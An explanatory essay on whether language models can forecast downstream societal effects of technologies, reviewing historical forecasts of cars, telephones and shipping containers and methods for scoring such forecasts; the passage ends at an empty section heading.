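# Can language models forecast the second- and third-order societal effects of new technologies?

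## What are second- and third-order effects, and what would it mean to forecast them?

A first-order effect is a direct result of using a new technology or applying a new policy. A second-order effect results from a first-order effect, and a third-order effect results from a second-order one. Downstream effects are all those of the second order or later. Governments, companies and professional futurists now ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about downstream effects. It is hard to test whether the answers are reliable, partly because many of the effects take decades to appear.

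The car is the usual example. Its first-order effect is faster travel. Drivers then want better roads, and governments build them, which is a second-order effect. The roads bring cheap land within reach of city jobs, and families move there. The resulting suburbs are a third-order effect because they depend on the roads.

Economists have tried to measure the last link in this chain. Between 1950 and 1990, the population of American central cities fell by 17%, while metropolitan areas as a whole grew by 72%. In *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?*, Baum-Snow (2007) asked how much of the decline came from new highways. Comparing cities that had many highways with cities that had few could mislead, because planners may have sent roads to places that people were already leaving. Baum-Snow therefore relied on the planned routes of the interstate system, which the government meant primarily for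 national defence (Brown University, 2006). He estimated that one new highway through a central city cut its population by about 18%, and that central cities would have grown by about 8% without the interstates. Cox, Gordon and Redfearn (2008) admired the work but, half a century after construction began, still questioned what anyone can reasonably learn from its findings.

### Why the order of an effect is not fixed

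The order of an effect depends on where the analyst starts. Suburbs are a third-order effect if the analyst starts with the car, but a second-order effect if the analyst starts with the highway programme, whose first-order effect is faster commuting. A National Academies report on technology assessment sorted assessments by their starting point: a technology, society, the environment, the individual, or a mixture. An analyst who starts with a housing shortage would treat the car as one of several possible remedies, and the numbering would change again.

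An effect's order also depends on how finely the chain is divided. Between "faster travel" and "road building" one could insert motorists' clubs, their lobbying and a fuel tax to pay for the roads. Suburbs would then be a sixth-order effect, even though the events were the same. The chain also loops back on itself, because a family in a suburb without a railway station needs a car, and more cars increase demand for roads. So a study's finding that a model does worse on third-order effects than on second-order ones may not hold if the chain is drawn differently.

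However effects are numbered, a downstream effect needs something else to happen first, and this affects its probability. Suppose a forecaster in 1900 gives an 80% chance that cars become common, an 80% chance of large-scale road building if they do, and an 80% chance of mass suburbs if both happen. The second and third figures are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities for one event given another. The chance of all three happening is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The chance of mass suburbs is higher, because they could also develop another way, such as through railways. If they had a 30% chance when cars or large-scale road building failed to arrive, which has a 36% probability, the total would be 0.51 + 0.36 × 0.3, or about 62%. Splitting one step into two should not change these totals, since the two new probabilities have to multiply to the old 80%.

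### Four tasks under one word

People use "forecast" for at least four different tasks:

- Listing possible effects: cars may change where people live.
- Giving their direction: city centres will lose residents.
- Giving their probability: there is a 70% chance that central cities will have fewer residents in 1990 than in 1950.
- Giving their size and date: the loss will be 17%, between 1950 and 1990.

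A forecaster can predict one effect correctly and get the next wrong. *The Marvelous Vogue of the Automobile*, an American newspaper article of 24 August 1899, predicted that every man would have his own automobile and that streets without horses would be far cleaner. Both forecasts were broadly right, at least for the United States. The article also predicted that electric vehicles would displace every other kind, with coin-operated charging points along the kerb, but petrol vehicles dominated the following century. It recognised that cars would change where people wanted to be, but got the direction of the change wrong. It argued that rubber tyres on smooth asphalt would make cities so quiet that nobody would need to go to the country for rest.

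Wells (1902), in *Anticipations*, correctly predicted that cities would spread but overestimated how far. His chapter on "the probable diffusion of great cities" cited towns such as Guildford, which better transport had already turned into suburban centres for London. He thought that practically all of Great Britain south of the Highlands would merge into one "urban region" with houses scattered everywhere, but most of that land is still countryside. Neither writer gave a probability for any of this, so we can't tell whether their confidence was justified.

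Science fiction writers have a saying that a good story should predict the traffic jam and not the car. Frederik Pohl repeated it in 1968 and credited it only to "somebody", apparently Isaac Asimov, according to Ball's *Predicting the traffic jam, not the automobile*. But predicting the traffic jam only names a possible consequence of the car. A transport ministry would also want to know how likely jams are, how bad they would be, and in which decade they would occur.

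The tasks also call for different evidence. A list of things that might happen can hardly be wrong, and readers may rate it as rich and plausible without learning whether any of it will happen. Research on language models has produced a fair number of these ratings and many measurements of accuracy on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Few studies directly measure accuracy on downstream effects, and neither ratings nor short-term accuracy can substitute for those measurements.

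### Why people miss these effects

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account in a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He distinguished "unanticipated" from "undesirable", since a surprise can be welcome. He named five sources of surprise. First, people lack knowledge. Second, they make errors, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. Third, they want the intended result of an action so badly that they ignore its other consequences, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Fourth, they act because their values demand it, whatever follows. Fifth, a public prediction can change what people do and so prevent the predicted event.

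Better forecasting can reduce ignorance and error. It helps less when a minister wants a bypass opened before the election, though a list of the likely effects at least makes them harder to overlook. Public predictions can also change the behavior they predict, and no technical improvement can fix this. If city officials read a convincing forecast of gridlock and build a metro, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful.

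In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can steer it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's own example of the car in 1908, when its design was easy to alter but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol.

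British parliamentary records from those years fit the example well. In Hansard (1908), the MP Harold Cox asked the government to consider banning from public roads any motor vehicle that could exceed fifteen miles an hour on level ground. Such a drastic restriction was still thinkable then. Cox's stated reasons were dust and damage to road surfaces. Two years earlier, in Hansard (1906), Colonel Warde had also complained about dust, as a danger to health.

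Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he looked for ways to do without it. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists several of his remedies, including keeping options open and managing how a technology becomes entrenched. In general, he advised favoring decisions that are quick and cheap to reverse. Croy replies that reversibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and how severe the mistakes will be. Someone who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have foreseen the cost of monitoring it either. Croy adds that predictability is a matter of degree. The consequences of the electric car were much easier to foresee in 1990 than those of the car were in 1908, even if nobody could foresee all of them.

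Croy's argument seems more convincing, and it sets a reasonable standard for language models. A forecaster can be useful early on without foreseeing everything, but its forecasts must be more accurate than whatever the decision-maker would otherwise have relied on, and they must arrive while change is still easy.

### Models, scores and human forecasters

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, which its developers tune by having it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems in steps. Each model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. For anything later, it depends on what the user supplies or what it can find with a search tool. The cutoff is important for testing because a model that "predicts" in 2026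 that the car will lead to suburbs may only be repeating its training data.

When a model gives probabilities, we can judge them by their calibration and Brier score. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions, so a lower score is better. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a city will open a ring road by 2030 and a 30% chance that the population of its centre will fall by then. If the road opens and the population doesn't fall, the forecasts score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for an average of 0.065. If the road doesn't open, the first forecast scores 0.64. Answering 50% to every question always gives a score of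 0.25.

Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If 30% of the events on a list occur, a forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone which events to prepare for. That forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. Someone who gave 90% to the events that happened and 10% to the rest would score 0.01.

The human standard for forecasting is the superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues identified the first superforecasters in tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. Researchers now compare superforecasters directly with language models, notably on ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of forecasting questions. Superforecasters have mostly been tested on questions that resolved within about a year, so their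 record, too, is little evidence of how well they can forecast third-order effects thirty years out.

Scenario planners prepare for several plausible futures without predicting which will occur. Royal Dutch Shell used this method in the 1970s to navigate the oil crisis, as UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* recounts. A set of scenarios contains no probabilities, so it can't be given a Brier score. Its quality depends on whether it covers the futures that matter and whether it helps anyone make better decisions.

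### Who is asking

There are already organised efforts to think through second- and third-order effects. In the summer of 2024, the policy group behind Aspen Digital's *Second and Third Order Effects of A.I* (2025) brought together technologists, historians, artists and philosophers to imagine what AI might do to societies over fifty years, using the washing machine and the car as precedents. People doing this work increasingly use AI as a tool.

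The best figures on how foresight professionals use AI come from *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a white paper by the World Economic Forum and the OECD. In mid-2025 the two organisations surveyed 167 foresight experts from 55 countries. Two-thirds already used AI in their work. Of those users, 69% applied it to trend analysis or clustering, 63% to developing scenarios and 60% to horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change. Predictive modelling was less common. Even in civil society groups, which used it most, only 33% of AI users did it. Of the four tasks, these professionals mostly use AI for listing.

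Of the respondents who had used AI for foresight, 43% called it essential or highly useful and another 47% called it moderately useful. They most often mentioned saving time as a benefit (39%) and unreliable, shallow or unoriginal output as a worry (30%). In the private sector, 93% of respondents said they had the relevant skills, compared with 53% in the public sector, where many decisions about steering a technology are made.

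The respondents came from three foresight networks, so the percentages may not hold for planners in general. The platforms they named most often were Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all of which have since received newer models. Some respondents complained that AI systems, because they build on existing knowledge, struggle to pick up low-probability signals and potential disruptions. The World Economic Forum and the OECD did not test this claim, since they surveyed users and did not compare any AI-assisted forecast with what later happened.

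## How well have people predicted the consequences of earlier technologies?

To judge a language model's forecasts, we need to know how well people have done without one. One way to find out is retrospective technology assessment, in which researchers collect predictions made about a technology when it was new and check them against what happened. *A retrospective technology assessment* (Coates and Finn, 1979) examines the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866. The best-known example is *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool.

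### Pool's study of the telephone

Pool and his students looked for predictions made between the telephone's invention in 1876 and the Second World War. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*, they read official documents, technical publications, speeches by government and business leaders, and marketing literature. They also read the work of journalists, historians and sociologists, and found that scholars had written surprisingly little about the telephone's social effects.

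According to Elon University's summary of the predictions researchers found, people expected the telephone to move homes and work out of the cities, change marketing and politics, help doctors, police and fire crews, take business from the post, damage the art of writing and bring about world peace. Several of these predictions came true at least in part. Homes and offices spread out, salesmen and campaigners started using the telephone, and emergency calls became routine. The telephone did not bring world peace, and the post did not collapse, since Americans went on sending more mail until the early 2000s. Journalists and reformers also forecast that the telephone would defeat crime. That looks naive now because criminals can use telephones too, which neither the developers of the telephone system nor experts in law enforcement had predicted.

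Pool thought the best forecasters were people who combined technical knowledge with a sense of the market, because they had to ask both what the equipment could do and who would pay for it. His main example was Alexander Graham Bell. In 1878, when most telephones still joined just two fixed points, Bell wrote to investors describing wires from homes, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any two of them, with further lines between cities. William Preece of the British Post Office also considered the market that year, but he misjudged it, arguing that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messengers and errand boys. That was a fair description of 1878, but Preece assumed that messengers would stay cheaper than telephones.

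Technical experts did not reliably predict social effects. John J. Carty, later chief engineer of the telephone company AT&T, correctly suggested in 1891 that telephones might one day work without wires. But he also expected a world telephone system to give all peoples a common language, or at least a common understanding of languages, and join them in "one brotherhood".

The industry also misjudged what its customers wanted. Fischer (1990), in *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité*, used the history of American telephone advertising to show that promoters saw the telephone as a descendant of the telegraph and assumed people would also use it for practical messages. Customers used it to chat, which the industry resisted before eventually accepting it. So the developers whom Pool admired predicted the network much better than its social use.

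It is also hard to tell which predictions "held". Homes and offices did spread out, but cars and cheap land also encouraged this. In *America Calling* (1992), as Rayman recounts, Fischer concluded that nobody could prove that the telephone had caused most of the changes people credited to it. He thought Americans had mostly used it to pursue their existing ways of life more vigorously. A prediction can therefore match the outcome without being right about the telephone's effect. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, makes such matches look more impressive.

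### Scored reviews of long-range forecasts

Other researchers have scored whole sets of forecasts. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, scored 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" by 2000. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored 81 statements about military technology in 2020 that five writers, one of them a novelist, had made in the 1990s. They also reported the results of two earlier reviews, by Fye and colleagues (2013) and by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011).

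| Review | Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as correct | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 years | Eight experts rated it, on average, at least a good prediction that had materialised | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20–30 years | A tested system, a product on sale or at least experimental use by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology events | 11 years or more | The event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon, either side of the forecast year | 14% |
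| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 developments in mental health care | 30 years | The development occurred, or failed to occur, as predicted | 72% |

These reviews contain almost no evidence about how well people predict social effects. All 81 military statements concern technologies. Kott and Perconti excluded the same forecasters' predictions of how armies would fight in 2020, although they thought many of them exceptionally prescient. Kahn and Wiener described their list as "technical innovations", and the eight best- and worst-rated items all concern whether something would exist, work or come into use. "Pervasive business use of computers" comes closest to a social effect, but it doesn't cover how the computers would change offices or jobs. The mental health forecasts may be closer to social change, but there are only 18 of them, and someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more right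 about one time in twenty.

The scoring rules probably explain much of the gap between 14% and 76%. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, a forecast made in 1996 for 2020 fails if the technology arrives before about 2013 or after about 2027. Kott and Perconti accepted any arrival by 2020, however early. They also dropped vague statements, removed the forecasters' caveats and kept some pairs of opposing forecasts. For example, one statement in their list predicts an electromagnetic gun operating on an aerial gunship, while another predicts that no ground or air platform will have electromagnetic guns, so at least one of the two was almost certain to be scored as correct. Their ten assessors, all senior US Army scientists, scored the forecasts about two years before the deadline.

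Accuracy scores also depend on who does the grading. The futurist Ray Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions in 2010 and counted 86% as correct. Luu's *Futurist predictions*, an essay grading well-known futurists, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. The two reviews did not cover exactly the same predictions, but no reasonable difference in samples would explain such a large gap. Many of the predictions were too vague to score, and a generous reader can count a vague prediction as correct.

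On the natural reading, Kahn and Wiener were also badly overconfident. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, cites their remark that they would "probably agree" with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. The book is ambiguous about how far they meant to predict anything. But if we assume they gave each item a 92% chance, and 45% of the items came true, their Brier score was about 0.47, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser adds that nobody polled other experts in 1967, so we can't tell how obvious the successful items were at the time.

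In Albright's review, forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while those in every other field were below about 50%. Kott and Perconti found a similar split, with 87% for technologies that gather, process or attack information and 65% for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright attributes the difference to computing already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend a trend. A 2012 review by Carie Mullins for the US Department of Defense is consistent with this explanation. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Mullins found that a forecast's method and time horizon mattered more than most of its other features, and that methods based on quantitative trends predicted timing better than expert opinion did.

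These trends mostly help predict what a device will be able to do and what it will cost. Kott and Perconti recommend scoring forecasts on this kind of technical readiness, because a technology's impact also depends on markets and politics. That makes scoring easier, but those also shape downstream effects, so a high score for readiness is weak evidence that anyone can predict such effects.

The most relevant review, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), checked American predictions from that period, about both technology and its effects, against the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field didn't help at all. More recently, superforecasters underestimated progress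 in AI.

### What analogy can supply

When there is no trend to extend, forecasters often look for a precedent. In April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, a University of Michigan team published *What's in the Chatterbox?* (Okerlund, Klasky and colleagues, 2022), which forecast the effects of language models by examining past technologies that resembled them in form, function or impact. The team concluded that language models would worsen environmental injustice, increase the demand for data, fit quickly into existing infrastructure, reinforce inequality, reorganise labour and expertise, and fragment society.

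Enough time has passed to check some of the details. The team expected people to use language models widely, and hundreds of millions soon did. The team also thought the models would probably translate poorly, even between English and Chinese, because developers trained them mostly on English text. By 2024, general-purpose language models were among the best systems in the main annual machine translation competition, though they remained weaker in languages with little written text. The team expected distrust to make people evasive and anonymous online. Some publishers did block the companies' web crawlers, but many ordinary users told chatbots about their health and marriages.

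Okerlund and colleagues made a chain of forecasts about data centres. They expected companies to build on cheap land and displace poor residents, as American highway planners had displaced more than 30,000 Black and immigrant families a year in the 1960s. They thought complaints about water and pollution were unlikely to affect where companies built, because governments would classify data centres as critical infrastructure, like oil and gas pipelines, and treat protest as a crime. Britain classified data centres as critical infrastructure in September 2024. But opposition has affected where companies build, at least in the United States. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre project, although the developer then pursued it outside the city limits. Residents elsewhere have complained about water, noise and electricity bills, much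 as the team expected, but data centres have not displaced people on the scale that highways did.

The highway precedent was a good reason to ask who lives on the land that builders find cheap, but it couldn't be used to predict the answer for data centres. A highway needs an unbroken strip through a city, while a data centre needs one large site with plenty of power, for which farmland is often suitable.

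An analogy can suggest an effect and how it might come about, but not how likely it is. Estimating that would require choosing a set of comparable technologies in advance and counting how many had the effect. The Michigan team drew on different precedents for different worries: highways for displacement, pipelines for legal status, and early cars for marketing. Almost any worry has a precedent somewhere, so finding one shows only that the effect is possible. A poorly chosen analogy can also hide an effect, as the telegraph did for the telephone industry. Some of the team's broadest conclusions, such as "increasing social fragmentation", had no measure or date in the summary, so nobody can really score them.

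### Do forecasters miss the traffic jam?

People also use the science fiction writers' saying about the traffic jam to mean that forecasters predict devices but miss their consequences. Ball, for instance, calls technology companies "notoriously poor" at anticipating unintended consequences.

Wise's result gives some support for this, as does a 1968 book in which experts imagined the world of 2018. The historian Jill Lepore reviewed the book fifty years later and concluded that most of the machines had "consequences wildly different from those anticipated" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?*, 2018). One contributor, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, correctly predicted networks carrying pictures and text but admitted that he could not guess how they would affect the world.

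However, Wise's gap could arise even if forecasters are good at predicting consequences, because most effects need the technology to arrive first. If 45% of the predicted technologies arrive, and forecasters are right about 80% of the consequences of those that do, only 36% of their predicted consequences will come true through those technologies. Their record on effects would look worse than their record on devices, even though they were better at predicting what a technology would do than whether it would arrive. A fair test would score predictions of effects only where the technology had arrived.

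Forecasters have also been wrong about a device but largely right about its effects. In a 1982 report, the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank, predicted that Americans would use teletext and videotex, early systems for showing text on television sets, throughout their daily lives. Both soon faded. But according to Poynter (2011), the institute also expected home information systems to transform business, school, family and political life, and warned of difficult privacy problems. These effects came through the internet instead. Infostory's *The trouble with predictions* (2014) quotes the Pew Research Center's view that the report got an impressive amount right. Pool did well in the 1968 book by starting from a cost. He expected storing information in a computer to become cheaper than storing it on paper, worked out what this would mean for tax, social security and census records,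 and asked whether anyone would have the legal right to combine them.

People's memory of past predictions is also selective and often unreliable. Lists of foolish predictions often include Western Union's refusal to buy Bell's patents, but IEEE Spectrum (1976) argued that the decision "wasn't so ridiculous after all", and the company was soon running telephones of its own. Another popular story is that President Hayes asked Bell in 1876 who would ever want to use a telephone, but Hayes did not become president until 1877. Scientific American found no evidence that Bill Gates ever said 640K of computer memory ought to be enough for anybody. A commenter on the forum discussion *Futurism's Track Record* says that unless researchers choose past predictions systematically, they may end up with those that were strikingly right or spectacularly wrong. Hardly anyone goes back to check the predicted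 consequences of a machine that failed, and consequences that everyone expected are less interesting to write about.

None of the scored reviews can show whether the saying is true, because it is about effects that nobody predicted. A reviewer can mark a prediction right or wrong, but to identify what forecasters missed, the reviewer would need a list of everything that happened. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their own study and say it is common in the field.

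Writers on the telephone named many of the effects that people still discuss, but they contradicted each other. Rayman's survey of the debate includes claims that the telephone would protect people's secrets and that it would expose them, and that it would strengthen communities and that it would dissolve them. H. G. Wells thought it would reduce traffic jams. Commentators credited it both with making skyscrapers possible and with drawing business away from city centres. A city planner in 1900 who read them all would not have known whether to prepare for growth or decline in the city centre.

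## How can a forecast of downstream effects be scored?

There are four main ways to score a forecast of downstream effects. Experts can rate how good a list of effects looks. Researchers can compare the list with effects that historians have documented. Forecasters can give a conditional probability for each step in a chain of effects, and researchers can score the steps whose conditions come true. Forecasters can also register answers to precise questions now, and researchers can score them once the outcomes are known.

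The shipping container is a convenient example because it has a clear starting date and historians have studied it closely. On 26 April 1956, a crane in Newark, New Jersey, lifted 58 aluminium truck bodies onto a converted tanker bound for Houston. Levinson, in *The Box That Shrank the World*, gives the loading cost as 15.8 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 a ton for an ordinary cargo ship, where dockers handled every sack and crate separately. Levinson traces many downstream effects to this saving, including the decline of the docks in Liverpool and Brooklyn, the boom in Asian exports, and salmon farming in Chile.

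Suppose someone in 1956 had asked a forecaster what the shipping container would lead to. The history in this example is real, but the forecasts and their scores are illustrative.

| Design | What it measures | Container example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | How good a list of possible effects looks | A panel rates "dock work will shrink" as plausible | Plausible effects may never happen |
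| Historian's list | How many known effects the forecaster listed, and sometimes their direction | Researchers check the list against Levinson's account | No historian's list is complete |
| Conditional forecasts | The probability of each step in a chain | "If ocean freight becomes much cheaper, there is a 40% chance that Asian clothing will overtake European" | A forecast gets no score if its condition fails |
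| Registered questions | Probability, size and date | "Will New York have fewer than 25,000 dockworkers in 1976?" | The answer may take decades |

### Rating a list

A panel can rate a list of predicted effects immediately, so ratings are the quickest way to learn anything about forecasts for a new technology. But they only measure whether the effects seem reasonable. In 1956, a panel might well have approved of the forecast that container shipping would make loading cheaper and so bring more cargo through Brooklyn and more work for its dockers. Each step makes sense, and trade did grow. But the old ports had narrow streets and unsuitable piers, so new ports took much of the cargo, and cranes replaced most of the dockers.

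The same panel might have rejected a correct forecast about container shipping. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) reports that many transport analysts at the time thought containers would remain a niche technology.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve this. Under the rubric in *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), a judge model awards one point for the correct first-order effect and one each for a plausible second-order and third-order effect. The forecast about Brooklyn's dockers could easily get full marks.

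Ratings also don't measure what a list leaves out. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) tested GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. They judged 511 of 514 harms that it suggested for AI systems to be very plausible, but it suggested none in two of the ten categories of harm they had found in news coverage.

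### Comparing a list with history

Suppose historians document 20 effects of the shipping container. A model lists 60 effects, and 12 of them each match a different effect on the historians' list. The model's recall, the share of documented effects that it listed, is 12/20, or 0.6. Its precision, the share of its own items that are correct, is at least 12/60, or 0.2.

Some of the 48 unmatched items will be errors, such as a forecast that passenger liners would carry most containers. Others may be correct but missing from the historians' list, so the true precision could be higher. A 1956 forecast that people would live in containers would have sounded ridiculous, and a historian of trade might not mention container housing, but Levinson notes that architects now design apartment buildings out of shipping containers. Historians also tend to write about effects that left good records, and some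 effects may not have happened yet.

So researchers should check the unmatched items, or at least a random sample of them. Suppose they check all 48 and find that 24 are real effects. Precision rises to 36/60, or 0.6. Recall rises to 36/44, or about 0.82, since there are now 44 known effects. But the rise in recall is misleading, because the researchers only added effects that the model had forecast. It would be fairer to collect lists from several models, human forecasters and historians, check every item, and score each forecaster against the combined list of real effects.

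Even a combined list will miss some effects, but the overlap between lists gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose one historian lists 20 effects, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first historian found two-thirds of the effects that the second one did. If she also found two-thirds of all the effects, there are about 30 in total, and five of them are on neither list. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate is probably too low here, because historians read each other's books and tend to notice the same effects.

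Recall also depends on the length of the list, since a model that lists 600 effects will match more of the effects that occurred than one that lists 60. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, which tested whether models could predict the topics of future machine learning papers. Because nobody can list every valid future idea, they allowed each model five ideas per forecast. They also counted each later paper towards only one idea, so a model couldn't score twice by rephrasing the same idea. For the container, researchers could compare each forecaster's top 20 effects.

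Another check is to score the same list against a different technology. "Workers will lose their jobs, prices will fall and unions will object" is true of both the container and the power loom. If the model's list for the container matched nine of 20 documented effects of the power loom, most of its 12 matches for the container would be weak evidence that it could forecast the effects of containers in particular. A high score may also come from contamination, since any recent model's training data probably includes text about Levinson's work.

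### Scoring a chain of conditional forecasts

Suppose that, instead of a list, the forecaster in 1956 gives a chain of probabilities:

- There is an 80% chance that most general cargo crossing the North Atlantic will travel in containers by 1970.
- If it does, there is a 50% chance that the real cost of ocean freight from East Asia to the United States will halve by 1984.
- If both happen, there is a 40% chance that the United States will import more clothing from East Asia than from Europe in 1985.

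The probability of the whole path is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.16. As with cars and suburbs, the final effect is more likely than the path because other things, such as lower tariffs, could also cause it. There is a 60% chance that at least one of the first two steps fails. If the final effect would still have a 25% chance in that case, its total probability is 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.31.

If all three events happen, the forecasts get Brier scores of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.36. Now suppose that containers take over the Atlantic but freight costs don't halve. The first two forecasts still score 0.04 and 0.25. The third gets no score, even if American shops fill up with Asian clothing, because it only applied if freight costs halved. Such an outcome is realistic. Bernhofen and colleagues cite the economist David Hummels's finding that ocean shipping rates rose between 1974 and 1984. Much of the container's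 benefit may have come from faster and more reliable delivery instead.

Forecasting websites handle failed conditions the same way. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of whether the value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion. Forecasters thought this was 56% likely if Microsoft's Bing gained at least 5% of the search market and 44% likely if it didn't. Asking both questions guarantees that one of them can be scored. But an investor might care most about the 12-point difference between the two forecasts, and no outcome can show whether that difference was right. The difference also may not be an effect of Bing's growth, since a common cause could drive both events.

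Forecasts of later effects are less likely to be scored, because more conditions have to be met first. If the container forecaster's probabilities are accurate, 100 similar chains would produce 100 scores for the first step, about 80 for the second and about 40 for the third. The problem is worse when the condition is a policy, because a government may drop the policy after reading the forecast. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Tetlock and colleagues that decision-makers need these conditional forecasts most, but that nobody can fully resolve them in the real world.

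Researchers can still check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose the forecaster gives the whole path a probability of 0.16 but gives Asian clothing only a 0.10 chance of overtaking European clothing. These probabilities are inconsistent, because Asian clothing overtakes European clothing whenever the whole path occurs. A gambler could buy a $1 bet on the clothing outcome from the forecaster for 10 cents, sell the forecaster a $1 bet on the whole path for 16 cents, and make at least 6 cents whatever happened. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calculated the largest guaranteed profit that someone could make in this way from models' forecasts about stock returns. It found substantial inconsistency, which adding irrelevant details could increase tenfold. The method doesn't require knowing what happened, so it works even when a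 condition never occurs. However, it can't show that forecasts are accurate, because consistent forecasts can still be badly mistaken.

Lee and colleagues used simulated worlds, which they could replay 1,000 times from the same starting point. If an event happens in 300 of the replays, its probability is about 0.3. A forecast of 0.5 then has an excess Brier score of (0.5 − 0.3)², or 0.04. This score measures the forecaster's error without the effect of luck in a single outcome. The US agency that sponsored Tetlock's tournaments had proposed a similar test for human forecasters in 2017, using games of Civilization.

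In one test, 24 language models read a report on a game of FreeCiv, an open-source version of Civilization, and made forecasts. They then received one true fact about what happened later and forecast again. When the fact made a real difference to the probability, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, and on average their new forecasts were no better than their old ones. None of the models beat a simple baseline that used results from other games and ignored the new fact.

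The models did better when Lee and colleagues introduced a vaccine into a simulated epidemic in a population of 5,000 and asked them how many people would catch the disease. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Their average error grew from 153 people after 40 days to 191 after 60.

These results may understate what models can do, because the researchers used the lowest reasoning settings where they could. But an epidemic with fixed rules is much simpler than a world economy adapting to the shipping container. A simulation of 1956 could produce only the effects its rules allowed, so it would be a poor test of whether a model could foresee Chilean salmon farms.

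### Registering questions now and scoring them later

New York had more than 50,000 registered dockworkers in the early 1950s. In 1956 a forecaster could have given a probability that there would be fewer than 25,000 on 1 January 1976. Nobody knew the answer yet, so neither contamination nor hindsight could have affected the forecast. Asking about several thresholds and dates would have tested whether the forecaster could predict the size and timing of the decline.

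Questions like this are now easy to produce in bulk. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI research agents to write 1,499 varied questions and to determine the answers several months later. The main problem is that third-order effects can take decades to appear, and the model that made the forecasts will be obsolete by then.

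Registered questions test only how well forecasters judge effects that somebody has already imagined. A New Yorker in 1956 might have asked how container shipping would affect dockworkers, but it's hard to imagine anyone asking about Chilean salmon. A partial solution is to have each model first list the effects it expects, and then turn the items into precise questions for every forecaster to answer.

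Near-term indicators can shorten the wait to score a long-range forecast. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about which earlier events would change their minds on whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the responses into 75 questions and asked eight superforecasters how much the answer to each would change their forecasts. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on forecasting websites.

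A question is informative if its answer is likely to change the forecast substantially. Suppose that in 1956 a forecaster gives a 30% chance that most of New York's dock jobs will be gone by 1990. She thinks there is a 50% chance that shipping companies will agree on a standard container by 1966. She will raise her forecast to 50% if they do and lower it to 10% if they don't, so either answer moves it by 20 points. She would raise her forecast to 90% if every major American port ordered container cranes within a year, but she thinks there is only a 1% chance of that. Asking whether it will happen is much less informative, because the answer would change her forecast by only about one point on average.

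Indicators are useful for deciding which questions to register, but they rely on forecasters' opinions about how the near future relates to the distant one. For example, shipping companies agreeing on a standard container doesn't confirm that dock jobs will disappear.

### Did the container cause it?

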